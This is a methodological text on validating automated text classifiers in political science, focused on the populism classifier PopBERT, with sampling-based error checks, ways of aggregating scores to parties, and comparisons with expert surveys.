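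Researchers often judge estimates of a party's position by whether they look right, because nobody knows the true position. Bruinsma and Gemenis applied more demanding checks to Wordscores estimates from the European election manifestos of 164 parties in 23 countries. They examined the scored words in context, compared the estimates with expert judgments, and tested whether the estimates predicted which group a party joined in the European Parliament. They concluded that Wordscores did not produce valid positions across countries, and argued that success on one type of validity cannot make up for failure on another.

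Suppose a populism classifier flags every insult. Many insults in parliament are aimed at ministers, so a reader who looks through the flagged sentences will find many convincing examples of anti-elitism. The classifier may even rank the parties plausibly. Its error becomes obvious only when the reader also sees the insults that have nothing to do with an elite.

A surprising prediction is not always an error, because the reader's expectations can be wrong. A party with a moderate reputation may have used populist language in a particular debate, and a classifier should not fail the check for detecting it. The reader can check a surprising result by reading the sentences behind it. If they don't fit the definition of populism, the classifier is wrong, whatever the party's reputation.

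### A stronger reading test

A researcher can turn the intuition check into a proper test with little extra work, mainly by choosing the texts at random and hiding the classifier's predictions from the reader.

The researcher first decides what would count as failure. For anti-elitism, the rule might be that the classifier fails if its precision could plausibly be below 70%. Without such a rule, a researcher who finds that 65 of 100 flagged sentences are right can still report that the predictions make sense.

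The researcher then divides the corpus into score bands and draws sentences at random from each. One band should lie close to the threshold, where the classifier is least certain and small changes in the cutoff matter most. The sample also has to include sentences that the classifier confidently rejected, because reading only flagged sentences cannot reveal the ones it missed.

The researcher then shuffles the sentences and removes the scores, the speakers' names and their parties. A reader who knows that a sentence comes from an AfD deputy may see populism in a remark they wouldn't notice from a Christian Democrat. If the classifier has learned the same association, the reader will accept its mistakes as correct. Removing the names and parties reduces this bias, though some sentences will still reveal the speaker.

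Removing the speaker also removes context, and whether that matters depends on what is being tested. PopBERT scores one sentence at a time, so readers who see only that sentence can judge how well it used the information it had. Showing readers the whole speech instead tests how much is lost by scoring sentences in isolation. It is better to run these as separate tests than to let each reader decide how much context to look up.

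At least two people should read every sentence independently, preferably people who did not build the classifier. Suppose both approve 70 of 100 flagged sentences, only one approves another 20, and both reject the last 10. Precision is then 70% if both readers must approve and 90% if one is enough. PopBERT's trained coders disagreed often enough that a gap of this size would not be surprising, and reporting only one of the two figures would hide it.

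### How much a sample can show

If readers judge 80 of 100 randomly chosen flagged sentences to be right, the estimated precision is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 87%. The classifier would narrowly pass the 70% rule. With 75 correct sentences, the interval would start at about 66% and the classifier would fail. For PopBERT, such a sample would help show whether the published precision of 0.81 holds across the whole corpus.

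Misses are harder to measure. Suppose readers find no anti-elitism in 300 randomly chosen rejected sentences. If 1% of all rejected sentences were misses, the probability of drawing 300 with no misses would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The researcher can be fairly confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a sample with no misses is three divided by the number of texts read.

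PopBERT rejected more than a million sentences, so if 1% of those were misses, it would have missed more than 10,000. The next table applies the same result, no misses in 300, to each of PopBERT's four dimensions. The last column assumes that 80% of the flagged sentences were flagged correctly.

| | Flagged sentences | Possible misses | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-elitism | 93,200 | 11,700 | 86% |
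| People-centrism | 26,400 | 12,300 | 63% |
| Left-wing host ideology | 15,100 | 12,400 | 49% |
| Right-wing host ideology | 6,300 | 12,500 | 29% |

Finding no misses in 300 rejected sentences is good evidence that PopBERT detects most anti-elitist sentences. With the same result for right-wing ideology, PopBERT could still be missing more than two thirds of the cases. Readers would have to check about 3,800 rejected sentences without finding a miss to bring the possible number of misses in that category below 1,000.

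Score bands direct the reading to where misses are likely, but the researcher then has to weight the results. In an invented example, 40,000 of the sentences rejected for anti-elitism lie just below the threshold and about 1,125,700 lie far below it. Readers check 150 from each band and find 30 misses in the band near the threshold and none in the other.

Pooling the two samples gives 30 misses in 300, or 10%, which would mean about 117,000 missed sentences in the corpus. That estimate is far too high because half of the sample came from a band that holds only 3% of the rejected sentences. Weighting each band by its size gives an estimate of 8,000 misses in the smaller band (20% of 40,000) and zero in the larger one. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the larger band, where the miss rate could be as high as 2%, which would add another 22,500 misses. Reading only borderline cases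 would leave that band unexamined.

A larger sample would narrow all of these ranges, but it would not help if the readers shared the classifier's misunderstanding of populism.

### Finding the intruder

Asking people whether a label makes sense encourages them to justify it. Researchers working on topic models dealt with this by giving readers a puzzle with a right answer. A topic model looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, without using labeled examples. Its output for each topic is a list of words, and the researcher has to decide what the topic is about, if anything.

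*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the word-intrusion test. A reader sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic, and the other is an intruder that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. In an invented example, the words are "budget", "deficit", "hospital", "tax", "debt" and "revenue". Most people would pick "hospital". If the five topic words have nothing in common, readers can only guess, and about one in six will find the intruder. The topic's score is the share of readers who find the intruder.

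A companion test checks how the model assigns topics to documents. The reader sees a document's title and an excerpt, along with several topics, and picks the topic that does not belong. This version is harder to score. The usual score compares the probability the model gave the true intruder with the probability it gave the reader's choice. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) points out that a model can score well with assignments that mean very little if it gives every topic nearly the same probability, because the two numbers are then close whatever the reader picks.

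The best-known result of the original study, by Chang and colleagues, is that models better at predicting the words of unseen documents may produce topics that make less sense to people. This was evidence that a standard statistical score could not replace human reading.

*Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart 2022) adapts these tests for social scientists who use topics as measures. Its procedure, which was tried on Facebook posts by US senators, has crowd workers check the researcher's labels as well as the word lists. In one task, a worker reads a document and picks the label that does not belong to it. In another, the worker picks the label that fits best. Checking labels is closer to what a classifier's user needs, because a coherent group of texts can still have the wrong name.

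The same idea could work for PopBERT. A reader would see three sentences flagged for people-centrism and one rejected sentence, the intruder, and would try to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. If the flagged sentences all mention taxpayers and the intruder is about fertiliser, readers will spot it without thinking about populism. A much better intruder would also mention taxpayers, but without praising them or taking their side.

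*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) describes human evaluation of topic models as still scarce compared with automated scoring, and names the cost of annotation as a main obstacle to word intrusion tests.

Informal reading, by contrast, is common. A 2025 review covered 789 topic-model studies published between 2004 and early 2022. In 54% of them, researchers inspected the model's output qualitatively, for example by judging whether the topics were plausible. Among studies with a substantive research question, the share was 77%. Qualitative inspection rose from under 40% of studies in 2011 to almost 70% in 2022, while the use of error rates such as precision and recall fell from about 60% to a third. The review probably overstates how often researchers validate their models, because it included only studies that contained a word beginning with "valid".

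The reviewers counted 445 differently described validation methods, merged them into 138, and found no sign that researchers were settling on a standard combination. They doubt that one is possible, because a topic model has no single correct output and its value depends on what the researcher wants to do with it. That argument applies less well to a classifier like PopBERT. Its developers wrote down what they wanted to measure before they trained it, so a reader can check each prediction against the codebook and find errors.

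## Adding up sentence scores to speakers and parties

Political scientists usually want to compare parties, or to see how a party's language changed after an election, rather than to know whether a particular sentence is populist. They therefore combine the sentence scores into one score for each speech, speaker or party. This step, called aggregation, also offers another way to check a classifier. People who follow German politics have a fairly clear idea of which parties should score highest, even though hardly anyone knows what share of a party's sentences should count as populist.

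Erhard and colleagues averaged PopBERT's scores over each party's sentences in each parliamentary term, leaving out contributions of fewer than four sentences. The AfD had by far the highest averages for anti-elitism and right-wing host ideology. Die Linke had the highest for left-wing host ideology, although the AfD also used a considerable amount of left-wing populist language. People-centrism varied less between parties. On an index combining anti-elitism and people-centrism, the AfD came first and Die Linke second. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD), who governed together for almost the whole period, were near the bottom.

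Erhard and colleagues also ranked individual deputies. Sahra Wagenknecht of Die Linke came first in the term that began in 2013, and two AfD deputies, Martin Sichert and Alice Weidel, ranked highest in the next. They describe the top-ranked deputies as prominent figures known for provocative statements, but give details for only two of the ten they list, Wagenknecht and Weidel.

Andreas Scheuer's second place for the first term is more surprising because he belonged to a governing party. This may be because PopBERT also counts attacks on the opposition as anti-elitism. It gives the sentence "The opposition is already on an intellectual summer break" a score of 0.89, so a government deputy who often mocks the opposition could rank high.

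Most of these results are what an observer of German politics would expect. They are weaker evidence of PopBERT's validity if a classifier with serious errors could have produced them too.

### What averaging does to errors

Suppose a researcher measures populism by the share of a party's sentences that a classifier flags. Some of the flagged sentences are truly populist, and their number depends on the classifier's recall. The others are mistakes, and their number depends on the false-positive rate, the share of truly non-populist sentences that the classifier flags. Adding the two gives:

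observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The table applies this formula to two invented parties.

| | True share | Recall | False-positive rate | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Party B | 2% | 80% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Party B, with more false positives | 2% | 80% | 12% | 13.4% |

When both parties have the same error rates, the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 6, and Party A looks about twice as populist as Party B when it is really five times as populist. Shared error rates multiply every gap by recall minus the false-positive rate, here 0.75. They can't reverse the order of the parties as long as the classifier flags a higher share of populist sentences than of other sentences.

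In the last row, Party B has a higher false-positive rate, perhaps because its deputies use angry words in purely technical complaints, and it now appears more populist than Party A. Collecting more speeches would not help, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of sentences.

A researcher who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

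For the last row, this gives (13.4 − 12) / (80 − 12), or about 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. However, the rates must be the party's own. Applying Party A's 5% false-positive rate to Party B would give a "corrected" share of about 11%.

The correction requires labelled data because the classifier's output reveals neither rate. If it flags 13.4% of a party's sentences, the party may be very populist or the classifier may be making many mistakes. Readers have to label a random sample from each party, and even 200 sentences may be too few. Suppose they check 200 non-populist sentences and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of them, or 5%. The real false-positive rate could easily be 3% or 7%. For a party with an observed share of 6.5% and a recall of 80%, the corrected share is 4.5% at a false-positive rate of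 3%, 2% at a rate of 5%, and an impossible negative number at a rate of 7%.

Published test scores are a poor substitute for such a sample. PopBERT's precision and recall for anti-elitism imply a false-positive rate of about 12%, assuming positives were as common in the test set as in all the labelled data. But PopBERT flags only 7.4% of the whole corpus, so the correction gives a true share of about −6%, probably because PopBERT has a lower false-positive rate on ordinary parliamentary speech than on the deliberately difficult test sentences.

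### Whether misses matter more than false positives

Erhard and colleagues argue that recall matters more than precision for a classifier like PopBERT. They reason that researchers will mostly use aggregated scores, and that aggregation can mitigate false positives but cannot recover missed sentences. Based on the formula, almost the opposite seems to be true for averages.

Missing the same fraction of populist sentences in every party preserves the ratio between the parties' scores, but wrongly flagging the same fraction of other sentences shrinks it. Suppose 10% of one party's sentences and 2% of another's are populist. A classifier that misses half of these and flags nothing else gives shares of 5% and 1%, so the first party still appears five times as populist as the second. A classifier that catches all of them but also flags 5% of the other sentences gives 14.5% and 6.9%, so the first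 party appears only about twice as populist.

The classifier's precision is also lower when populism is rare, because false positives make up more of the flagged sentences. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% for both parties, 64% of Party A's flagged sentences are truly populist, compared with 25% of Party B's.

The argument works better when the aggregation rule requires several flags. Suppose a speech counts as populist only if the classifier flags at least three of its sentences. In a speech of 40 sentences with no populism, a false-positive rate of 1% gives a 33% chance of at least one false flag but less than a 1% chance of three or more, if the errors are independent. The rule filters out most false positives, and it can also make up for misses. If a speech contains six populist sentences and recall is 80%, the classifier has a 98% chance of flagging at least three.

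Erhard and colleagues also suggest raising the threshold to reduce false positives. This should work, but the classifier will then miss more populist sentences.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Averaging reduces random noise. Erhard and colleagues count 84,132 sentences from Die Linke in the second term, the smallest record of any party group in PopBERT's corpus. If a classifier flagged 10% of them, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 0.2 percentage points. The real margin is larger because sentences from the same speech resemble each other. Even a margin several times as wide would be small, though, so most of the error that matters at the party level is systematic.

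A constant bias is a systematic error that shifts every party's score by the same amount. Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, used three language models to score the sentences of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election. On a scale from 0 to 5 for environmental protection, the average scores were higher than experts' ratings by 0.48 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.87 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute the gap mainly to the difference between what parties promise and what they do. That difference may explain much of the gap, but not why the models' averages differ, since all three models scored the same sentences. At least part of the gap must therefore come from the models, and averaging did not remove it.

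A constant bias makes the levels wrong but doesn't change the order of the parties. Differential error, whose rate differs between the groups being compared, is worse because it can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found such errors in a study of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about parents' hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, marking each answer for themes such as religious aspirations or low educational ambition. The researchers then had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 apply 19 of the codes, with detailed instructions and four worked examples for each code. For comparison, they trained small classifiers on the sociologists' codes.

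The language models applied most codes too often, and overused some far more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but with ChatGPT's codes the ratio was about 3.

Ashwin and colleagues checked whether the errors depended on who was speaking by trying to predict them from the interviewees' characteristics, including refugee status, education, income and the sex of the eldest child. Random errors should not be predictable in this way. The small classifiers' errors were predictable for only one of the 19 codes, which is about what chance would produce at the usual 5% significance level, while the language models' errors were predictable for many. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) later published a journal version that also covers Llama 3. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, summarises the four-model results as showing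 biased errors in ten of the 19 codes.

These errors changed the study's conclusions. According to the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children more often than hosts did, and parents of boys and parents of girls did not differ significantly. According to ChatGPT's codes, refugees expressed low ambitions slightly less often than hosts, though not significantly, and parents of boys did so significantly more often than parents of girls. A researcher who relied on ChatGPT would have reported a gender gap that the sociologists' codes do not support, and a larger sample would only have made the researcher more confident in it.

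The models are old, and the interviews were English machine translations, so a current model working from the original language might do much better. Better models would not solve another problem, which is that "error" in this study means disagreement with the sociologists, whose codes were also used to train the small classifiers. If the sociologists had judged refugees' answers more strictly than hosts' answers, the classifiers would have copied the bias and passed the test. Pita argues that because the small classifiers succeeded, the difficulty of the task can't explain the language models' errors. Their success shows that the answers contained enough information to predict the sociologists' codes, but not that those codes were unbiased.

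Researchers could run the same test on PopBERT, using party in place of refugee status. There are two reasons to expect its error rates to differ between parties. Sentences by AfD deputies received 1,097 of the 1,452 marks for right-wing ideology in the labelled data (76%), so PopBERT may have learned to associate the AfD's favourite words with right-wing populism. It also seems to misclassify some attacks on the left as right-wing populism, which would affect some parties more than others. The published precision and recall combine all parties, but Erhard and colleagues released their labelled sentences. Researchers should therefore be able to calculate separate rates for each party, though only for that unusually difficult sample.

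Differential error more plausibly explains small gaps between parties than large ones. Suppose a classifier flags 15% of one party's sentences and 7% of another's. If the parties are equally populist and recall is the same for both, their false-positive rates must differ by about 8 points to produce this gap. A 1-point gap requires a difference of only about 1 point. Differential error is therefore less likely to account for the AfD's large lead on anti-elitism than for the order of parties with similar scores.

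### Combining anti-elitism and people-centrism

A single populism score for a party has to combine anti-elitism and people-centrism. Erhard and colleagues multiplied the party's average scores for the two. They compared this with three other rules, named after the social scientists Bollen, Goertz and Sartori. Those rules come from *When the Whole is Greater Than the Sum of its Parts* (Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen, 2020), a study of populist attitudes among survey respondents.

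The table compares a party that scores 0.20 on anti-elitism and 0.05 on people-centrism with one that scores 0.10 on both.

| Index | Rule | 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | Product of the two scores | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Bollen | Mean | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| Goertz | Minimum | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sartori, threshold 0.08 | 1 if both scores exceed the threshold, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

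The two parties tie under the product, but the first scores higher under the mean and the second scores higher under the minimum. Under the Sartori rule, the result depends on the threshold. Both parties would count as populist at a threshold of 0.04.

The right rule for combining the two dimensions depends on how populism is defined. With the mean, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on the other, so a party that constantly attacks elites but never appeals to the people can still rank high. The minimum doesn't allow this. The product is a compromise, because it is zero if either dimension is absent but otherwise lets a high score on one partly make up for a low score on the other.

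Researchers sometimes choose an aggregation rule that does not fit their definition of a concept. Wuttke and colleagues found that most studies of populist attitudes treated every component as necessary, but the most common way of combining them was factor analysis, which in effect produces a weighted sum. Someone who strongly distrusts elites can then get a high populism score without believing in a virtuous people.

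Using the mean or the minimum also assumes that a given score means the same thing on both dimensions. PopBERT flags anti-elitism about three and a half times as often as people-centrism, so the minimum will often be the people-centrism score and the mean will mostly reflect anti-elitism. Researchers can rescale the scores, but a party's result then depends on which other parties are in the comparison. The Sartori index has a similar problem with PopBERT because Erhard and colleagues set each threshold at the 75th percentile of scores, so a text could stop counting as populist merely because other texts became more populist.

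The product avoids the scaling problem, since doubling everyone's people-centrism score would double every product and leave the ranking unchanged. But it exaggerates differences, because a party that scores twice as high as another on both dimensions gets a product four times as large. Taking the square root of the product, which gives the geometric mean, removes this exaggeration without changing the ranking.

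Erhard and colleagues found similar party results under all four rules, although the AfD's lead was especially large under the product, as expected from the arithmetic. The AfD's first place doesn't depend on which rule is used. But this is little evidence that PopBERT's scores are correct, because all four rules use them. If PopBERT wrongly flagged many AfD sentences on both dimensions, the AfD would rank too high under every rule.

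False positives also weaken the main advantage of the product, which is that a party that never appeals to the people should get an index of zero. If the false-positive rate for people-centrism is 1%, the classifier finds such appeals in 1% of that party's sentences, and the party's index rises with every attack on the elite.

The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. Suppose a party gives two equally long speeches. In the first, 40% of the sentences are anti-elitist and none are people-centric, and in the second it is the other way round. The party averages 0.20 on each measure, and the product of those averages is 0.04. Calculating the product for each speech and then averaging gives zero. Multiplying the party averages, as Erhard and colleagues describe doing, can therefore give a high score to a party whose deputies use both kinds of language but never in the same speech.

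### Deputies with short speaking records

Rankings of speakers are less stable than those of parties. The PopBERT team retrained the model with different settings between the 2023 preprint and the published article. Three of the ten names in the speaker ranking changed, although the speeches covered the same period.

| Rank | 2013–2017, preprint | 2013–2017, published | 2017–2021, preprint | 2017–2021, published |
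|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wagenknecht | Wagenknecht | Sichert | Sichert |
| 2 | Kipping | Scheuer | Weidel | Weidel |
| 3 | Zimmermann | Kipping | Reichardt | Dahmen |
| 4 | Scheuer | Zimmermann | Riexinger | Reichardt |
| 5 | Krellmann | Göring-Eckardt | Curio | Hess |

The politicians at the top of the list stayed the same, but two from Die Linke and one from the AfD dropped out. Two Greens (Katrin Göring-Eckardt and Janosch Dahmen) and another AfD deputy replaced them, so fourth or fifth place in such a list means very little.

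A deputy's score is less reliable than a party's, partly because it rests on far fewer sentences. AfD speeches in the second term averaged about 36 sentences, so a deputy who gave ten speeches would have about 360. If 3% of this deputy's sentences are typically people-centric, we would expect about 11 such sentences, but chance could easily produce anything from 5 to 17. Because the index is a product, the deputy's score would be more than three times as high with 17 as with 5.

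Rankings make this worse because the top places tend to go to people who are populist and whose scores were also raised by chance. Suppose 100 deputies each have a record of 40 sentences and typically use populist language in 10% of their sentences. By chance, about four of them will reach 20% or more. A deputy with the same habits and 1,000 sentences almost never will. Dahmen joined parliament in November 2020, with less than a year of the term left, and a short record may have contributed to his third place.

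The simplest remedy is to leave out deputies with fewer than a minimum number of sentences. Researchers can also report a range for each deputy's score by repeatedly drawing random sets of the deputy's speeches and recalculating the score. They should draw whole speeches, because sentences from one speech share a topic and a mood and so are not independent.

A third option is to pull short records towards the party average. Suppose the average is 10%, and the researcher adds 160 imaginary sentences, 16 of them populist, to every deputy's record. A deputy with 8 populist sentences out of 40 falls from 20% to 12%, while one with 200 out of 1,000 falls only to 18.6%. In practice, researchers estimate the size of this adjustment from how much deputies really differ. The adjusted scores are better for ranking deputies, but they aren't evidence that deputies resemble their parties, because the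 adjustment assumes that they do.

### Averaging probabilities or counting labels

A researcher can average PopBERT's sentence scores or count the sentences above a threshold. Erhard and colleagues compared parties by their average scores and used thresholds to report how much of the corpus was populist.

Averaging sentence scores and taking the share of sentences above a threshold can give very different results. Suppose 30 of the 100 sentences in a speech score 0.99 for anti-elitism and the rest score 0. The average is about 0.30, and the share above the threshold is 30%. If every sentence scored 0.30 instead, the average would be about the same, but the share would be zero because no sentence would reach PopBERT's threshold of about 0.42.

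Averages make better use of the scores if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the sentences with a score of 0.30 are truly anti-elitist. PopBERT may not be calibrated for the whole corpus, because it learned from a set in which anti-elitism was much more common. Counting flagged sentences doesn't require calibration, but it treats a score of 0.43 the same as one of 0.99, and the total can still be wrong. The number of flagged sentences divided by the number that truly belong to the category equals recall divided by precision. For anti-elitism in PopBERT's test set, this is 0.88/0.81, so PopBERT flagged about 9% too many. For right-wing ideology, it flagged about 3% too few.

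Very low scores can also add up. The online appendix prints five randomly chosen sentences with little or no anti-elitism, and their people-centrism scores range from 0.01 to 0.04. If ordinary sentences typically score 0.02, they alone would give every party an average of nearly 0.02, about as large as the share of sentences PopBERT flags for people-centrism (2.1%). This would make parties look more alike, and it may be one reason why people-centrism varied less between them than anti-elitism did. Five sentences are too few to tell, but researchers could check by comparing the averages with the flagged shares.

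### Sentences that do not address the issue

Most sentences in a parliamentary speech are about neither elites nor the people. Erhard and colleagues removed the first sentence of each contribution, which is usually a greeting, but kept other routine remarks. Those remarks lower a party's score, which is appropriate for measuring how much of its language is populist. To measure how harshly deputies talk about their opponents, the researcher should divide by the number of sentences about opponents. Otherwise, a deputy who spends half of every speech on technical details will seem milder than one who makes the same attacks in shorter speeches.

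The choice of how to count off-topic sentences matters even more when the score measures a position. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 sentences in one manifesto are about climate policy, with an average support of 4 out of 5. Another manifesto of the same length has 400 such sentences, with an average of 1. If off-topic sentences count as zero, the first party scores 0.2 and the second 0.4, so the party that opposes climate policy appears more supportive of it. Corti and Siraj therefore left off-topic sentences out of the position score and counted them as zero only when measuring salience, which is how much attention a manifesto gives the issue. They describe the treatment of these sentences as an open question.

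Leaving out off-topic sentences requires the model to identify them. In the same study, GPT-4o classified about 4% of 23,932 sentences as on topic, compared with 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. As a result, some party scores were based on very few sentences. For the German satirical party Die PARTEI, each model classified only one or two of 43 sentences as relevant. Researchers should report the number of sentences behind each score so that readers can spot such cases.

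These decisions can also introduce differential error. If a model classifies a sentence as about climate policy only when it mentions the climate, it would miss many of the most hostile sentences from a party that attacks climate policy mainly by defending cheap petrol and the right to drive. The party's average score would then make it look greener than it is.

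## Comparison with expert surveys

Expert surveys are a firmer standard for checking a ranking of parties than the opinion of one researcher who knows German politics. The researcher judges the ranking after seeing it, whereas the surveys collect ratings from many specialists who don't know the classifier's results. Erhard and colleagues compared PopBERT's party averages with two such surveys, the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) and the Populism and Political Parties Expert Survey (POPPA).

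### How experts rate parties

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), which has run since 1999, asks political scientists to place their country's parties on numerical scales, such as from extreme left (0) to extreme right (10). A party's score is the average of their answers. PopBERT's comparison uses the wave from February to May 2020 (Chapel Hill Expert Survey, 2020), in which 421 specialists rated 277 parties in 32 countries. Jolly, Bakker and colleagues (2022) report in *Chapel Hill Expert Survey trend file, 1999-2019* that the team had contacted 1,803 experts, so fewer than one in four took part, or about 13 per country. For the latest wave, from late 2024, Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025) count 609 experts for 31 countries, about 20 per country, in *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*.

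The *Populism and Political Parties Expert Survey (POPPA)* concentrates on populism. Its first wave, which Erhard and colleagues used, ran from April to July 2018 and included 294 experts in 28 countries, according to Radboud University's page on the survey. Experts rate each party from 0 to 10 on five aspects of populism: anti-elitism, people-centrism, treating the people as indivisible, assuming they have a single will, and seeing politics as a struggle between good and evil. In *The anatomy of populist ideology*, Meijers, Huber and Zaslove (2026) average the five ratings into one populism score.

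Erhard and colleagues needed only the two dimensions that PopBERT measures. The table paraphrases the closest questions, based on their descriptions in Pew Research Center's *NATO Gets High Marks From Member States*.

| | CHES | POPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-elitism | How salient is anti-establishment and anti-elite rhetoric for the party? | How far do its attitudes toward the establishment and elites characterise the party? |
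| People-centrism | Does the party want the people or elected politicians to make the most important decisions? | Does the party believe that sovereignty should lie exclusively with ordinary people? |

Polk, Rovny and colleagues (2017) introduced the CHES question on anti-elitism with the 2014 wave, in *Explaining the salience of anti-elitism and reducing political corruption*. It is a good match for PopBERT because it asks how much a party uses a kind of rhetoric. The questions on people-centrism are a worse match. A deputy who praises hard-working taxpayers and accuses the government of robbing them is people-centric under PopBERT's codebook, but may have no interest in referendums. Erhard and colleagues write that the survey dimensions only "roughly correspond" to theirs.

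### How far to trust the experts

The average of 13 experts' ratings is not very precise. If the ratings of a party have a standard deviation of 2 points on the 0 to 10 scale, their average has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, or about 0.9 with 20 experts. This random error lowers the survey's correlation with any other measure. If 80% of the variation in a survey's party scores reflects real differences, even a perfect classifier would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.89, the square root of 0.8.

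Some evidence suggests that the averages are reliable. Party families have kept rather stable positions on European integration over decades of CHES waves, even though European politics has changed a great deal. Pew Research Center also found that CHES and POPPA agreed on whether each party it classed as populist was left, right or centre. But those are easier questions, and agreement about left and right doesn't establish that experts can tell a moderately populist party from a slightly populist one.

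Errors that the experts share are harder to detect, because adding respondents would not reduce them. *Populism Meets AI* (Jung, Chatterley and colleagues, 2025) mentions two. Experts may rate a party only relative to its domestic competitors, so that a 7 in one country is not equivalent to a 7 in another. They may also have strong prior views about which parties "count" as populist. The first problem matters little for a comparison within the Bundestag, but the second could affect it. An expert who has read for years that the AfD is populist will probably give it a high score on every populism question.

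Another difficulty is that expert surveys and classifiers measure different things. CHES asks about the position of a party's leadership, and experts draw on everything they know about the party, including its campaigns, interviews and record in office. Meijers and colleagues call expert surveys an "indirect, reputation-based measure". PopBERT classifies only parliamentary speeches, whichever deputy gives them. A party that is restrained in parliament but aggressive on Facebook should get a lower score from PopBERT than from the experts, and that gap would not mean either score was wrong.

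Expert scores are not gold labels, and political scientists also use texts to validate them. Polk and colleagues, for example, checked the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) against positions derived from party manifestos.

### Six parties

Erhard and colleagues compared the surveys with PopBERT's averages for the term that began in 2017, when six party groups sat in the Bundestag. They report Pearson correlations, which are 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

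| | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-elitism, CHES | 0.872 | 0.21 to 0.99 |
| Anti-elitism, POPPA | 0.830 | 0.06 to 0.98 |
| People-centrism, CHES | 0.785 | −0.07 to 0.98 |
| People-centrism, POPPA | 0.823 | 0.03 to 0.98 |

Erhard and colleagues describe these correlations as strong and conclude that PopBERT's results "align well" with the experts' ratings. The intervals, calculated here from the published correlations, give much weaker support for that conclusion.

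The calculation uses Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a number z whose sampling error is close to a bell curve:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.872, z is 1.341. With six parties, the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.577, and the interval for z is 1.341 ± 1.96 × 0.577, or 0.210 to 2.473, which converts back to correlations of 0.21 to 0.99. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a rather weak relationship to almost perfect agreement. For people-centrism and CHES, they are also compatible with no relationship. If Erhard and colleagues had found 0.872 with 25 parties, the interval would have been 0.73 to 0.94.

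Researchers want to use the correlation as evidence that PopBERT measures populism, including in other terms and other parliaments. For that purpose, the six parties are a small sample, even though they were all the groups in the Bundestag. There would be no larger population to generalise to if the claim were only that PopBERT's averages lined up with the experts' for these parties in this term.

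The four correlations are not independent confirmations. They all use the same six parties, and both surveys draw on specialists who read the same research and newspapers.

With so few parties, one unusual party can produce most of a correlation. In this invented example, the classifier's results for parties A to E are unrelated to the experts' ratings.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
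| Sentences flagged | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 15% |
| Expert rating | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The correlation for the first five parties is exactly 0. Adding party F raises it to 0.86, about the same as PopBERT's best result. The AfD's average for anti-elitism was by far the highest in the Bundestag, so PopBERT's correlation could also be largely due to one party. A plot of the six points would show whether it is. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the parties, is less sensitive to an extreme value, and in the example it is 0.43.

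### Many correlations at once

Researchers who measure several concepts must decide which of them to compare with which survey scores. In *HEBID*, Mor-Lan, Rivlin-Angert and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect 12 social identities, such as "Rightist" and "Ultra-Orthodox", in Facebook posts by Israeli politicians. They calculated the share of each party's sentences that expressed each identity and correlated these shares with party scores from CHES-Israel, an Israeli version of the expert survey. Of the 21 correlations they report, 13 are significant at the 5% level, with absolute values from 0.71 to 0.94.

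If no identity were related to any expert scale, about one of the 21 correlations would be significant by chance. Thirteen were significant, so the classifier has clearly picked up something that the experts also see, although the individual results are less uniform.

| Expert scale | Identity score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left–right | Capitalist | 0.87 |
| | Socially-oriented | 0.01 |
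| | Capitalist minus Socially-oriented | 0.42 |
| Traditional social values | Conservative | 0.43 |
| | Liberal | −0.84 |
| | Conservative minus Liberal | 0.82 |
| Salience of reducing corruption | Honest | 0.66 |

Mor-Lan and colleagues published the full list of correlations. Reporting only the strongest one for each scale could have made the classifier look good on all of them. The full list shows that talk about welfare and health care was unrelated to a party's economic position. The pair in the last row narrowly misses the 5% level, even though it is among the closest in meaning, since "Honest" covers statements about corruption and integrity in public office.

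Counting significant results overstates the evidence because the tests overlap. "Conservative minus Liberal" is the difference between two scores that are also tested separately. When Mor-Lan and colleagues analysed which identities occur together, they found one main dimension, with left-wing identities at one end and right-wing identities at the other. A classifier that could only place parties from left to right might therefore pass many of the 21 tests. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0024, and four of the 13 correlations would meet that threshold.

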